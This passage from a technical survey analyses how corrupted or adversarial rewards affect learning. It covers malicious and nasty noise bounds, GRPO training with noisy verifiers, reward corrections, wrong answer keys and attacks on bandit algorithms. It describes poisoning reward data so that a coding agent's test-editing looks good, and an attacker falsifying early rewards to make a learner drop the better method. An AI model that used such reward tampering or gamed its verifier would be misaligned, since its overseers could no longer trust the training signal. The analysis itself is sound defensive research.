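- v with its correct label, with probability (1−η)ε;
- v with the wrong label, with probability η.

The last two probabilities are equal when η = ε/(1+ε). At that rate v comes with each label equally often, and the data has the same distribution whichever of the two rules is true. A hypothesis must assign v a label, and if that label is wrong, its error is at least ε. A learner that succeeds with probability 1−δ under one rule therefore fails with probability 1−δ under the other. If the adversary controls more records than it needs, it can fill the extra ones with honest examples, so higher rates don't help the learner.

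Suppose there are 1,100 records and the corruption rate is 1/11, so about 100 are fake. The 1,000 genuine records consist of 900 ordinary solutions and 100 edits correctly marked 0. The fakes are 100 edits falsely marked 1. The learner therefore has 100 records in favor of marking edits 0 and 100 in favor of marking them 1, and if it chooses 1, it will be wrong on 10% of the genuine records.

The theorem applies the breakdown point to one part of the data. Only 9% of all the records are false, but half of the records about edits are. At η = 0.1, half of the edit records are false when edits make up 11.1% of the genuine distribution, which matches the earlier threshold of about 111 edits in 1,000. The 11.1-point limit in the two-action calculation assumes that fakes make up a tenth of the records for each action. If they instead make up a tenth of the whole data set, an adversary can concentrate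 them on a rare action and hide a much larger gap.

### Minimising mistakes

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the simplest learning method, matches Kearns and Li's limit. It picks the rule in the family that disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are fake. The true rule fits all 900 genuine records, so it disagrees with at most 100 labels, and so does the rule ERM picks. In the worst case, that rule's disagreements are all on genuine records, and it gets 100 of the 900 wrong, or 11.1%. In general, if a share η of the records is fake, the worst-case share of mistakes on genuine records is η/(1−η), and with a large enough sample the error on fresh cases comes close to it.

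Kearns and Li showed, as Servedio recounts, that for a finite family of rules, any procedure for finding a rule that nearly fits the data can tolerate malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε, even if that rule isn't the best fit.

### Answering with a coin toss

Kearns and Li's proof assumes that the hypothesis always gives the same answer for a given case. A randomised hypothesis can instead give each answer with some probability. If it labels an edit good half the time, it is wrong about edits half the time whichever rule is true, so its error is ε/2 rather than ε.

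Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, worked out how far this idea goes. They proved that even randomised hypotheses cannot guarantee an error below

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

They could approach this figure only with samples larger than the number of possible cases, which amounts to memorising every case. With samples of a reasonable size, their method achieved a factor of 6/7 instead of 1/2.

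This explains why surveys quote two different thresholds for the same theorem. Diochnos gives ε/(1+ε), while Servedio gives 2ε/(1+2ε), and both credit Kearns and Li. Setting η/(1−η) equal to ε gives Diochnos's threshold, which applies when the hypothesis must give one fixed answer in each case. Setting half of η/(1−η) equal to ε gives Servedio's, beyond which even a randomised hypothesis fails. For a target error of 10%, the thresholds are 9.1% and 16.7%, and between them a learner can succeed only with a randomised hypothesis.

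The coin toss has to be part of the hypothesis. If the learner instead tossed one coin during training and committed to the rule it selected, its error would still average ε/2 over many training runs. But the error would be ε in half of those runs, and the PAC criterion requires success in nearly all of them.

It remained open for 27 years whether the factor of 1/2 was achievable with a reasonable amount of data. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) notes that no argument pitting two truths against each other can force the expected error any higher, but an argument with many truths might have done so. In April 2026 Blanc settled the matter with an algorithm that comes within any chosen margin γ of the limit, using

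$$O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

records. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is: the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. If a factor of 0.51 is good enough, the requirement grows only in proportion to 1/γ, apart from logarithmic factors.

The learner can't identify the genuine records, so Blanc's algorithm searches for a hypothesis that would do well whichever rule in the family is true. It keeps a weighted mixture of rules. In each round, it runs ERM on a reweighted sample to find the rule that would make the current hypothesis look worst, then adds that rule to the mixture. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ, no rule makes the hypothesis look bad. To judge a new case, the final hypothesis usually draws seven rules from the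 mixture and takes a majority vote, though in 3 predictions out of 19 it uses a single rule. The vote amplifies the mixture's leaning. If three quarters of the mixture labels a case good, the hypothesis labels it good about 90% of the time. For the edits in Kearns and Li's construction, the mixture is evenly split, so the vote is equally likely to go either way. The algorithm doesn't require η as an input.

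Randomising reduces the average error, but it doesn't show whether editing is good or bad. The learner also doesn't always need to randomise every time it answers. The lower bound for fixed answers depends on a single case, such as v, having a large share of the probability. Blanc shows that when no single case does, a learner can toss the coins once for each case and keep the resulting answers, with nearly the same error. If it treats each edit as a separate case, for instance, it permanently approves about half of them.

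### When the adversary can only change labels

Against an adversary that chooses which labels to change, the lowest error a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee is 2η, which is higher than under malicious noise. ERM achieves this because the true rule and the chosen rule each disagree with at most a share η of the labels, so they disagree with each other on at most 2η of the cases. No deterministic hypothesis can guarantee a lower error, because two rules may disagree on a case that occurs with probability 2η. The adversary can then change half of that case's labels so that they are evenly split whichever rule is true, and the learner can't tell the rules apart.

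Randomised hypotheses bring the limit down to η. Blanc's method limits the hypothesis's error against each candidate rule to the amount of corruption the adversary would have needed if that rule were true. In the earlier sample of 1,000 episodes, 50 edits are labeled 0 and 100 are labeled 1. If editing is bad, the adversary changed 100 labels, so the hypothesis may be wrong in up to 10% of episodes. If editing is good, only 50 labels are false, so it may be wrong in up to 5%. A hypothesis that calls edits good with probability q has an error of 0.15q in the first case and 0.15(1−q) in the second. Only q = 2/3 satisfies both conditions. Editing is in fact bad, so the error is 10%, which equals η. A learner that followed the majority would be wrong about all the edits and have an error of 15%.

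Some papers report an optimal error of η for ordinary ERM in this setting. Blanc points out that they measure error against the corrupted labels rather than the true ones, which explains the apparent contradiction. The difference is critical for rewards, because a hypothesis that predicts the observed reward well may be predicting the tampering.

In nasty noise, the adversary chooses which records to replace and may change everything in them. The lowest error a learner can achieve then depends on whether it is given the frequency of each kind of case in the uncorrupted data.

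| Corruption model | Best error with fixed answers | At η = 0.1 | Best error with randomised answers | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1−η) | 11.1% | half of η/(1−η) | 5.6% |
| Adversarial label corruption | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution of cases | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution of cases | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

The learner can get that knowledge from a clean sample of cases without labels. If edits make up 15% of the clean cases but 25% of the corrupted records, someone must have inserted some, and the learner can count those insertions towards the total corruption. So for reward data, a trustworthy record of what the agent did can lower the error even when nobody has checked whether its actions were good.

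### What efficient algorithms achieve

All of these limits concern information and apply even with unlimited computing time. Halfspaces, the weighted-sum rules introduced earlier, show how much computing time matters. With clean labels, each record gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy all of them. Once some labels are false, there may be no such weights, and the learner has to work out which inequalities to give up. This makes ERM for halfspaces NP-hard in the worst case, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. The intractability result mentioned earlier, for labels that an adversary picks, also covers methods other than ERM.

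Kearns and Li also found a general way to make a fast learner tolerate malicious noise, but only at a very low rate. If the original learner needs s clean records, the modified one tolerates a noise rate of roughly log(s)/s. It runs the original learner on separate samples, enough times that one sample should be clean, and then uses fresh data to choose among the resulting hypotheses. At noise rate η, a sample of s records escapes corruption with probability about e^(−ηs). This equals 1/s when η is ln(s)/s, so about s attempts should be enough. With s = 1,000, the tolerable rate is around 0.7%. The information limit for a target error of 10% is 9.1%, thirteen times as high. Servedio writes that beating log(s)/s for every distribution seems quite challenging, except for trivial families of rules.

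Much better results are available for well-behaved distributions. In September 2026, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, gave an algorithm for halfspaces that comes within γ of the optimal error η under nasty noise, provided that the features follow a standard normal distribution. Earlier efficient algorithms had achieved 2η at best. Theirs does not search for the best-fitting halfspace at all. It uses polynomials of low degree, which can approximate a halfspace well when the data is normal. With k features the running time is

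$$k^{\tilde{O}(1/\gamma^2)}$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in k for any fixed γ, but for γ = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100, so the algorithm is far from practical at that precision. Klivans and colleagues also showed that a fast ERM subroutine, where one exists, is enough to reach the optimal error efficiently for any family with a finite VC dimension. Blanc had left that question open five months earlier.

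So a corruption rate can be harmless in principle and still be too high for every known fast algorithm. The efficient guarantees also depend on assumptions about the genuine cases, and Kearns and Li's construction shows how much error an awkward distribution can cause. In *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, for example, the distributions that force its lower bound on error all violate the condition under which its efficient algorithm works.

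### Low error on average, over the same distribution

A guarantee of this kind has a precise form. Take malicious noise and ERM. Whatever the distribution D, whichever rule in the family is true, and whatever the adversary does with its share η, a large enough sample gives the following with probability at least 1−δ:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq f(x)\,] \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \gamma$$

The probability on the left is an average over fresh cases from D, the distribution that supplied the genuine records. The bound limits the total error but not where it falls. At the start of the coding agent's training, edits make up 1% of attempts. A hypothesis that approves every edit and judges everything else correctly therefore has an error of 1%, which is within the 11.1% that the bound allows at η = 0.1 and would even meet a target of 2%. Only about 10 in 1,000 records are honest records of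 edits, so the adversary can bring this about by corrupting slightly more than 1% of the records, which is enough to outnumber the honest ones.

The guarantee also does not extend to any other distribution. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest. Diochnos describes the assumption that training and deployment share one distribution as typical of machine learning and usually crucial to rigorous results. The hypothesis that approves every edit has a 1% error only while edits make up 1% of attempts. If a new policy raises that share to 30%, the hypothesis's error also rises to 30%.

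## Reward errors that are random once the true reward is known

A random error is a reward error whose probability depends only on the true reward, which makes it class-conditional noise applied to rewards. An adversary does harm by choosing which records to falsify, but random errors are not selected this way. They are the mildest case a reinforcement learner can face, and most optimistic claims about noisy rewards assume them.

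### Why the ranking survives

Suppose a verifier passes 60% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, so that J is 0.3. If r* is the true reward of a response (0 or 1) and r the observed one, the expected observed reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid r^*\,] = \text{FPR}\,(1-r^*) + \text{TPR}\;r^* = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. The false positive rate raises every response's expected reward by the same amount, and J shrinks the difference between good and bad. A method that solves 80% of tasks earns 0.54 on average, and one that solves 50% earns 0.45. The better method comes out ahead whenever J is positive, which means whenever the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1. If both rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, so any η below one half will do.

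An adversary who controls a tenth of the records could hide a gap of 11 points however much data the learner had. With random errors, the learner can still detect any gap, but it needs more data to do so. In the example, the errors shrink the gap from 30 points to 9, and the learner needs about 13 times as many attempts to tell the two methods apart with the same confidence.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method described earlier, subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the false positive rate and leaves J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which introduces another important factor.

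### The share of bad responses over time

Rad and colleagues worked out what happens when a model trains on such verdicts for a long time. In the simplest version of their model, each response to a prompt is either good or bad, and b is the share of bad ones. The derivation uses the log-odds of b, z = ln(b/(1−b)).

1. An average GRPO update with step size α changes z by αb(1−b) times the mean advantage of bad responses minus that of good ones.
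2. That difference equals −J/s(b), where s(b) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.
3. A small change in z changes b by b(1−b) times as much.

Together these give

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\alpha\,\frac{J}{s(b)}\,\big[\,b(1-b)\,\big]^2, \qquad s(b) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \quad q = \text{TPR} - J\,b$$

with q the overall pass rate. Every factor on the right except J is positive as long as the policy produces some responses of each kind. The sign of J therefore decides the direction of learning. With J above zero, b falls towards 0. With J at zero it has no tendency to move. With J below zero it climbs towards 1, and training steadily makes the model worse.

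Rad and colleagues sum this up as noise changing the "rate, not fate" of training, and estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a J = 0.5 verifier as with a perfect one. The equation gives longer delays late in training. With the J = 0.3 verifier above, reducing b from 50% to 5% takes about five times as many steps as with perfect verdicts, and reducing it to 0.5% takes about twelve times as many. When verdicts are perfect and the model is nearly always right, the observed rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the effect of the few remaining failures. False negatives remove this magnification by keeping the rewards varying. In the long run, b shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and only 1/t with them.

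A fuller version of the model includes several kinds of good and bad responses. The most common correct method gradually crowds out the other correct ones. But among bad responses, the more common kinds shrink faster, so those that remain become evenly spread across the kinds. Random errors therefore don't build up any particular bad habit.

### What the equation takes for granted

The equation describes the average of many small updates, each computed from fresh responses. Real groups contain perhaps 8 or 16 responses, so chance also moves b. If a model never solves a problem, there are no good responses to reinforce, and b stays at 1. The equation also applies only when the errors are random, which rules out a verifier that passes every edited test.

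J can also change during training. Rad and colleagues note that the two error rates may drift as the policy and the verifier change together, in which case the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. A positive J measured before training then does not guarantee that J will stay positive. Their experiments keep the error rates fixed, and they leave drifting rates to future work.

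The claim about fate also depends on leaving out a common ingredient of training, the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model (usually the one training started from). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analysed training with this penalty. If g is the share of good responses and β the weight of the penalty, each round of their idealised training sets

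$$\ln\frac{g_{\text{new}}}{1-g_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{g_{\text{ref}}}{1-g_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\,s}$$

where s is again the standard deviation of observed rewards (up to a small stabilising constant). The reward pulls the model away from the reference and the penalty holds it back, so training settles at a balance. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that noise always makes this balance strictly worse, and Rad and colleagues likewise find that the resting point depends on J once there is a penalty. More training doesn't close the gap.

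How much this matters depends on β. If the reference model is right half the time, a heavy penalty of β = 2 gives a final success rate of 76% with perfect verdicts and 57% with J = 0.3. With β = 0.1, both rates are above 99%.

### Experiments with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Python problems, using 10,239 for training and 594 for validation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for 1,410 steps with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and flipped the unit-test verdicts independently at random. They ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

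| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction every time. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, so it can't confirm that noisy and clean training reach the same endpoint. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on whether they do.

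The two rows with J = 0.3 differ, and they conclude that false positives do more harm. Their equation partly predicts this at the start of training. When few responses are correct, a verifier with no false positives passes almost nothing, so s(b) is small and each pass gets a large weight. J/s(b) is about 1.6 for this verifier, against 0.7 for the verifier with no false negatives. In groups of eight the advantage is smaller, because many groups contain no passes and produce no update. Late in training the same equation favors the verifier with no false negatives, so the ranking might not last.

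The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong responses may have contributed. A deteriorating model may write responses that run past the length limit, and the training software gives those a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. If so, the error rates changed during an experiment designed to hold them fixed.

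*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* varies which verdicts flip together. It trains Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming tasks from MBPP and scores it on 90 others by the average share of tests passed, with a deduction for responses that contain no code block. In the main experiment, each time a prompt comes up, an independent random draw with probability η reverses every test result for all responses to it. Training without flipped results gives a score of 0.890, averaged over two fixed checkpoints late in training. The loss from that score stays under 1 point for η up to 20% and is about 2 points at 30%, and performance drops substantially at 40%. These figures are averages over three to six runs, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

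A group flip reverses every reward in a group, and therefore the sign of every advantage. The policy gets the correct advantages A with probability 1 − η and −A with probability η, for an average of (1 − 2η)A, which is JA. The ranking of responses within a group is either entirely right or entirely backwards, whereas flipping individual responses scrambles it. The expected rewards are the same in both cases, but the expected advantages may differ because GRPO normalises each group after the errors occur. At η = 10%, the best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with group flips, 0.864 when whole responses flipped independently and 0.854 when single test results did. Each kind of individual flip had only two runs.

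Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the best-known example of tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates expected rewards with a second network. When they flipped the rewards for a question, they flipped them for all four responses. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

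Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on individual responses to do little except slow convergence. The MBPP results suggest that such errors do more than slow convergence, though the task and algorithm were different.

### The same J, very different losses

Lv and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that rate, which should only have slowed learning. They blame the model's weak reasoning. This may matter because the equation's factor [b(1−b)]² is about 28 times smaller when 95% of responses are bad than when half are, so the average push towards good responses may be too weak to overcome chance.

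El Mansouri and colleagues found large losses with J well above zero. They trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty, and flipped each response's verdict independently. Their experiments include the verifier from the example above, with a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4. The table compares those results with others at similar values of J.

| Experiment | Model and test | J | Clean | Noisy |
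|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 0.3 | 48.9 | 34.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 65.7 | 50.2 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 to 16.0 |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 0.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
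| Lv and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |

El Mansouri and colleagues report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points across all their settings. Gupta and Joshi reconcile these losses with the "rate, not fate" result by arguing that the fixed budget and the penalty can turn a delay into a permanent loss. They add that the main runs omitted clipping, a standard limit on how far one update may change a response's probability, and that restoring it in a short trial raised the noisy score by about 6 points. None of this explains why one model lost 0.2 points and another 27 in the same study with the same error rates, so J is a good guide to the direction of learning but not to the number of points lost.

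### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Rewards assigned purely at random raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, in a study by Rulin Shao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi recount. If J decides the direction of learning, the random rewards should have produced no gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition problems.

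Three explanations have been proposed for why training on random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, even when rewards are random, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in code happens to work well on mathematics. Another group suspects that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a fresh benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, finds gains in some models outside the Qwen family, and attributes the gains to the strength of the model. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

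On any of the three accounts, a model can improve for reasons unrelated to the verdicts, which also weakens the evidence for tolerance. Lv and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, less than two points below the result with 40% of questions flipped, then declined as the responses grew too long to finish. So most of the climb from 5% to 72% didn't require correct verdicts, and it is hard to tell how much the model learned from the noisy ones. The Python experiment of Rad and colleagues is better evidence in this respect, because random rewards added only 0.6 points there.

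### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows the error rates can try to undo their effect. The backward correction, which comes from supervised learning, inverts the formula for the expected reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

If bad responses pass 30% of the time and good ones 60%, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 2.33 and for a fail to −1. Good responses then average 0.6 × 2.33 − 0.4 = 1 and bad ones 0.3 × 2.33 − 0.7 = 0, which are the true rewards. The correction requires knowing both error rates. It makes rewards accurate on average but individual rewards more variable, because their spread grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the difference between the two pass rates.

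Correcting the rewards alone has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the group's standard deviation with an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. In one comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with corrected rewards alone and 79.1% with both changes. The first two procedures are identical by the paper's own algebra, so the difference of nearly four points between them probably reflects variation from run to run. The gain of under three points from making both changes is hard to distinguish from that variation.

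El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction mostly on Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. For this variant, the correction amounts to dividing the reward part of every update by J, which restores its weight against the KL penalty but adds no information about which verdicts are false. Accuracy rose in every setting they report for this variant, by up to 6.7 points on mathematics with real reward models. In a test with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 59.8% without it and 65.7% on clean rewards. Removing noise can't by itself beat clean rewards, so something else also helped. They suggest a regularising effect, and larger updates might also have contributed.

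To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems, with 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, and counted the reward model's mistakes. They made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. If the reward model accepts the mistakes of the model being trained more often than these, the estimated false positive rate is too low. The number of examples needed for a given relative precision grows with 1/J², so the worst verifiers need the most examples to calibrate.

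*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) develops a backward correction and a forward one, which needs only the false negative rate (FNR). The forward correction counts a pass as FNR and a fail as −(1 − FNR). If the FNR is 0.4, good responses average 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, whatever the false positive rate (FPR). Bad responses average −J, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR. The average update therefore points in the right direction, and the unknown FPR affects only its size. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model can estimate the FNR during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. When the errors came from answer formats, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, it gained between 1.2 and 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

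### When the errors depend on the question

Both corrections assume that the same pair of rates applies to every question. A wrong answer key violates that assumption, because it marks every correct response to its question wrong and every response that repeats the key's mistake right.

Suppose 20 of 100 answer keys are wrong, and half of the bad responses to those 20 questions match the key. If all questions draw equal numbers of good and bad responses, the overall false negative rate is 20%, the false positive rate is 10%, and J is 0.7. But on those 20 questions, the false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 50%, so J is −0.5. Both corrections still train the model toward the wrong answer that matches the key. The backward correction turns a pass into 1.29 and a fail into −0.14, which widens the gap between the wrong answer and the correct one from 1 to 1.43. The forward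 correction gives the wrong answer 0.2 and the correct one −0.8.

In principle, the backward correction would work with separate error rates for each question, because dividing by a negative J reverses the inverted rewards. But measuring those rates requires checked responses to the same question, and anyone who can check them has little need for the faulty answer key.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong answer keys harm training. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) challenges earlier findings that training on entirely incorrect answers lowers performance by only about 5% (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training discussed here). Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, made wrong keys from a model's own mistakes, but found that 16.4% of these were actually correct and had been marked wrong because the original key was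 incomplete or the comparison program had failed. A wrong key that the model never matches gives no reward and leaves the model unchanged, but one that matches a mistake the model often makes rewards that mistake repeatedly. With wrong keys of the second kind, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Only rechecking the keys helped; the forward correction didn't, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

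## Corruption budgets for a learner that chooses its own data

An adversary who watches the learner can do more harm with fewer false rewards than random errors or wrong answer keys, which do not depend on what the learner has inferred so far. A learner that chooses its own actions uses early rewards to decide what to try later, so a few false rewards at the right moment can stop it from collecting the data that would correct them.

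### The corrupted bandit

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) formalizes this problem. A learner plays a multi-armed bandit with K actions for T rounds, and each action has a fixed distribution of true rewards between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner settles on a probability for each action.
2. Chance produces a true reward for every action.
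3. The adversary, who knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces the rewards with any others between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an action and observes the altered reward for that action only.

The adversary does not know in step 3 which action the learner will draw. Its corruption budget C limits the total size of its changes, counting the largest change in each round:

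$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \,\lvert\, r_t(a) - r^*_t(a) \,\rvert$$

Here r*ₜ(a) is the true reward of action a in round t, and rₜ(a) is the altered reward. Turning one action's pass into a fail uses one unit of the budget, whether or not the learner takes that action. Lykouris and colleagues had in mind click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, to make it look unpopular.

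Regret here means lost true reward. Older algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, keep regret to the order of √T over T rounds however an adversary chooses the rewards, but they measure it in observed rewards. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, point out that such an algorithm can offset large losses on the genuine rounds with large gains on the false ones, so its measured regret can be low even though it has failed at what the designer wanted.

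### A small attack on elimination

Suppose a learner chooses between two methods of solving programming tasks in each of 10,000 rounds. Method A truly passes 90% of the time and method B 60%, so B's gap Δ is 0.3. An outside attacker can alter test results before they reach the learner, with a budget of C = 100.

A common algorithm, active arm elimination, tries the actions in turn and keeps an average for each. After n tries it also computes a margin of error,

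$$w(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KT/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which the average will respect throughout the run with probability 1−δ. When one action's average exceeds another's by more than the two margins together, the algorithm drops the worse action for good. With δ = 5%, the margin is about √(6.8/n). If nobody interferes, B drops out after about 300 tries and the total regret is about 91. In general an action with gap Δ needs on the order of log(T)/Δ² tries and therefore costs log(T)/Δ in regret.

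The attacker turns every pass by method A into a fail. A's average is then 0 and B's is about 0.6, so the learner eliminates A after about 76 tries of each. This takes about 68 units of the budget, because A would have failed some of those tries anyway. The attacker can then stop, because the learner uses B for the rest of the run and gets no more data on A that could correct the mistake. The learner's regret is nearly 3,000.

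The same budget would do almost no harm if the sample were fixed. If the learner tried each method 5,000 times before comparing them, 100 false rewards could move an average by at most 0.02, while the gap between the methods is 0.3. But trying B 5,000 times adds 1,500 to the regret. Elimination avoids most of that regret by deciding early, when it has little data and each false reward moves the average much further.

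### Wider margins and slower layers

A learner that knows C can allow for it. Among n tries of an action, corruption can shift the average by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the margin. The best action is then safe from elimination (with high probability), and the total regret is of order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\log(KT/\delta) + C}{\Delta_a}$$

where a* is the best action. They note that a closer analysis replaces C/Δ with C alone.

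In the example, the wider margins lead the learner to try B about 1,290 times even if the attacker does nothing, for a regret of 387. If the attacker spends all 100 units making the methods look alike, the learner tries B about 1,720 times and the regret is roughly 520. That is far less than 3,000, but the wider margins add regret even when there is no attack, and the learner must be told C.

To avoid both problems, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of elimination side by side. In each round the learner picks one copy at random, choosing copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). The first copies learn fast and are easy to fool. The later ones learn slowly but receive only a small random share of the corruption. With C = 100, the seventh copy runs in one round out of 128 and receives less than one unit on average. When a slow copy eliminates an action, all the faster copies drop it too.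 The regret is of order

$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \frac{K\,C\,\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

and the algorithm does not need to know C. The corruption is multiplied by 1/Δ, however, so small gaps make it expensive. The algorithm is also slow. In a run of 10,000 rounds the seventh copy gets only about 78 of them, and it would take at least 77,000 rounds to eliminate method B.

### Sampling at random, in phases

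Gupta and colleagues found a simpler method with a better bound. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never eliminates an action. (The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse".) It works in phases that grow longer:

1. At the start, the estimated gap of every action is 1.
2. For each phase, the algorithm plans λ/(estimated gap)² tries of each action, where λ is a constant that depends weakly on K, T and δ. Actions that look good get more tries.
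3. In each round of the phase, it draws an action at random, with probabilities in proportion to the planned tries.
4. At the end of phase m, it estimates the gaps again from that phase's rewards alone. It sets no estimate below 2^(−m), so no action gets more than λ·4^m tries in the next phase.

The random draws in step 3 prevent the adversary from concentrating on one action. Suppose a phase has N rounds, n of them planned for method A, and the adversary spends Cₘ units on A's rewards. It has to choose the rounds before the learner draws its actions, so only about a share n/N of the corruption lands on tries of A. Averaged over n tries, the shift is

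$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{N}\,C_m = \frac{C_m}{N}$$

The number n cancels. An action that the learner rarely tries is no easier to misrepresent than a popular one, because corrupting its average requires a budget proportional to the whole phase. (The proof allows twice this shift, to cover unlucky draws.)

This also limits how much a successful deception can cost. To hide a gap of Δ, the adversary must spend an amount proportional to ΔN. A bad action then gets at most about 4N tries in the next phase, which costs at most about 4ΔN, so the learner loses only a constant multiple of what the adversary spent. Each phase discards the old data, and the leftover effect of a deception on regret at least halves from one phase to the next. With K actions, the total regret is at most of order

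$$K C + \sum_{a \neq a^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log\!\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\right)$$

In BARBAR's bound, corruption adds to the usual regret instead of multiplying it, and the algorithm still doesn't need C as an input. For example, when gaps are as small as √(K/T), even a learner with clean rewards has regret of order √(KT). BARBAR keeps that rate for any C up to about √(T/K), whereas the layered algorithm's bound worsens with the first unit of corruption.

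Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0, which an adversary makes look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2, or 50 when C = 100. Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor of K in BARBAR's bound is necessary, but they showed that BARBAR itself sometimes incurs it. If the adversary makes the best action look worthless for a whole phase, every action looks equally good, and the learner tries all K equally often throughout the next phase, which is very long.

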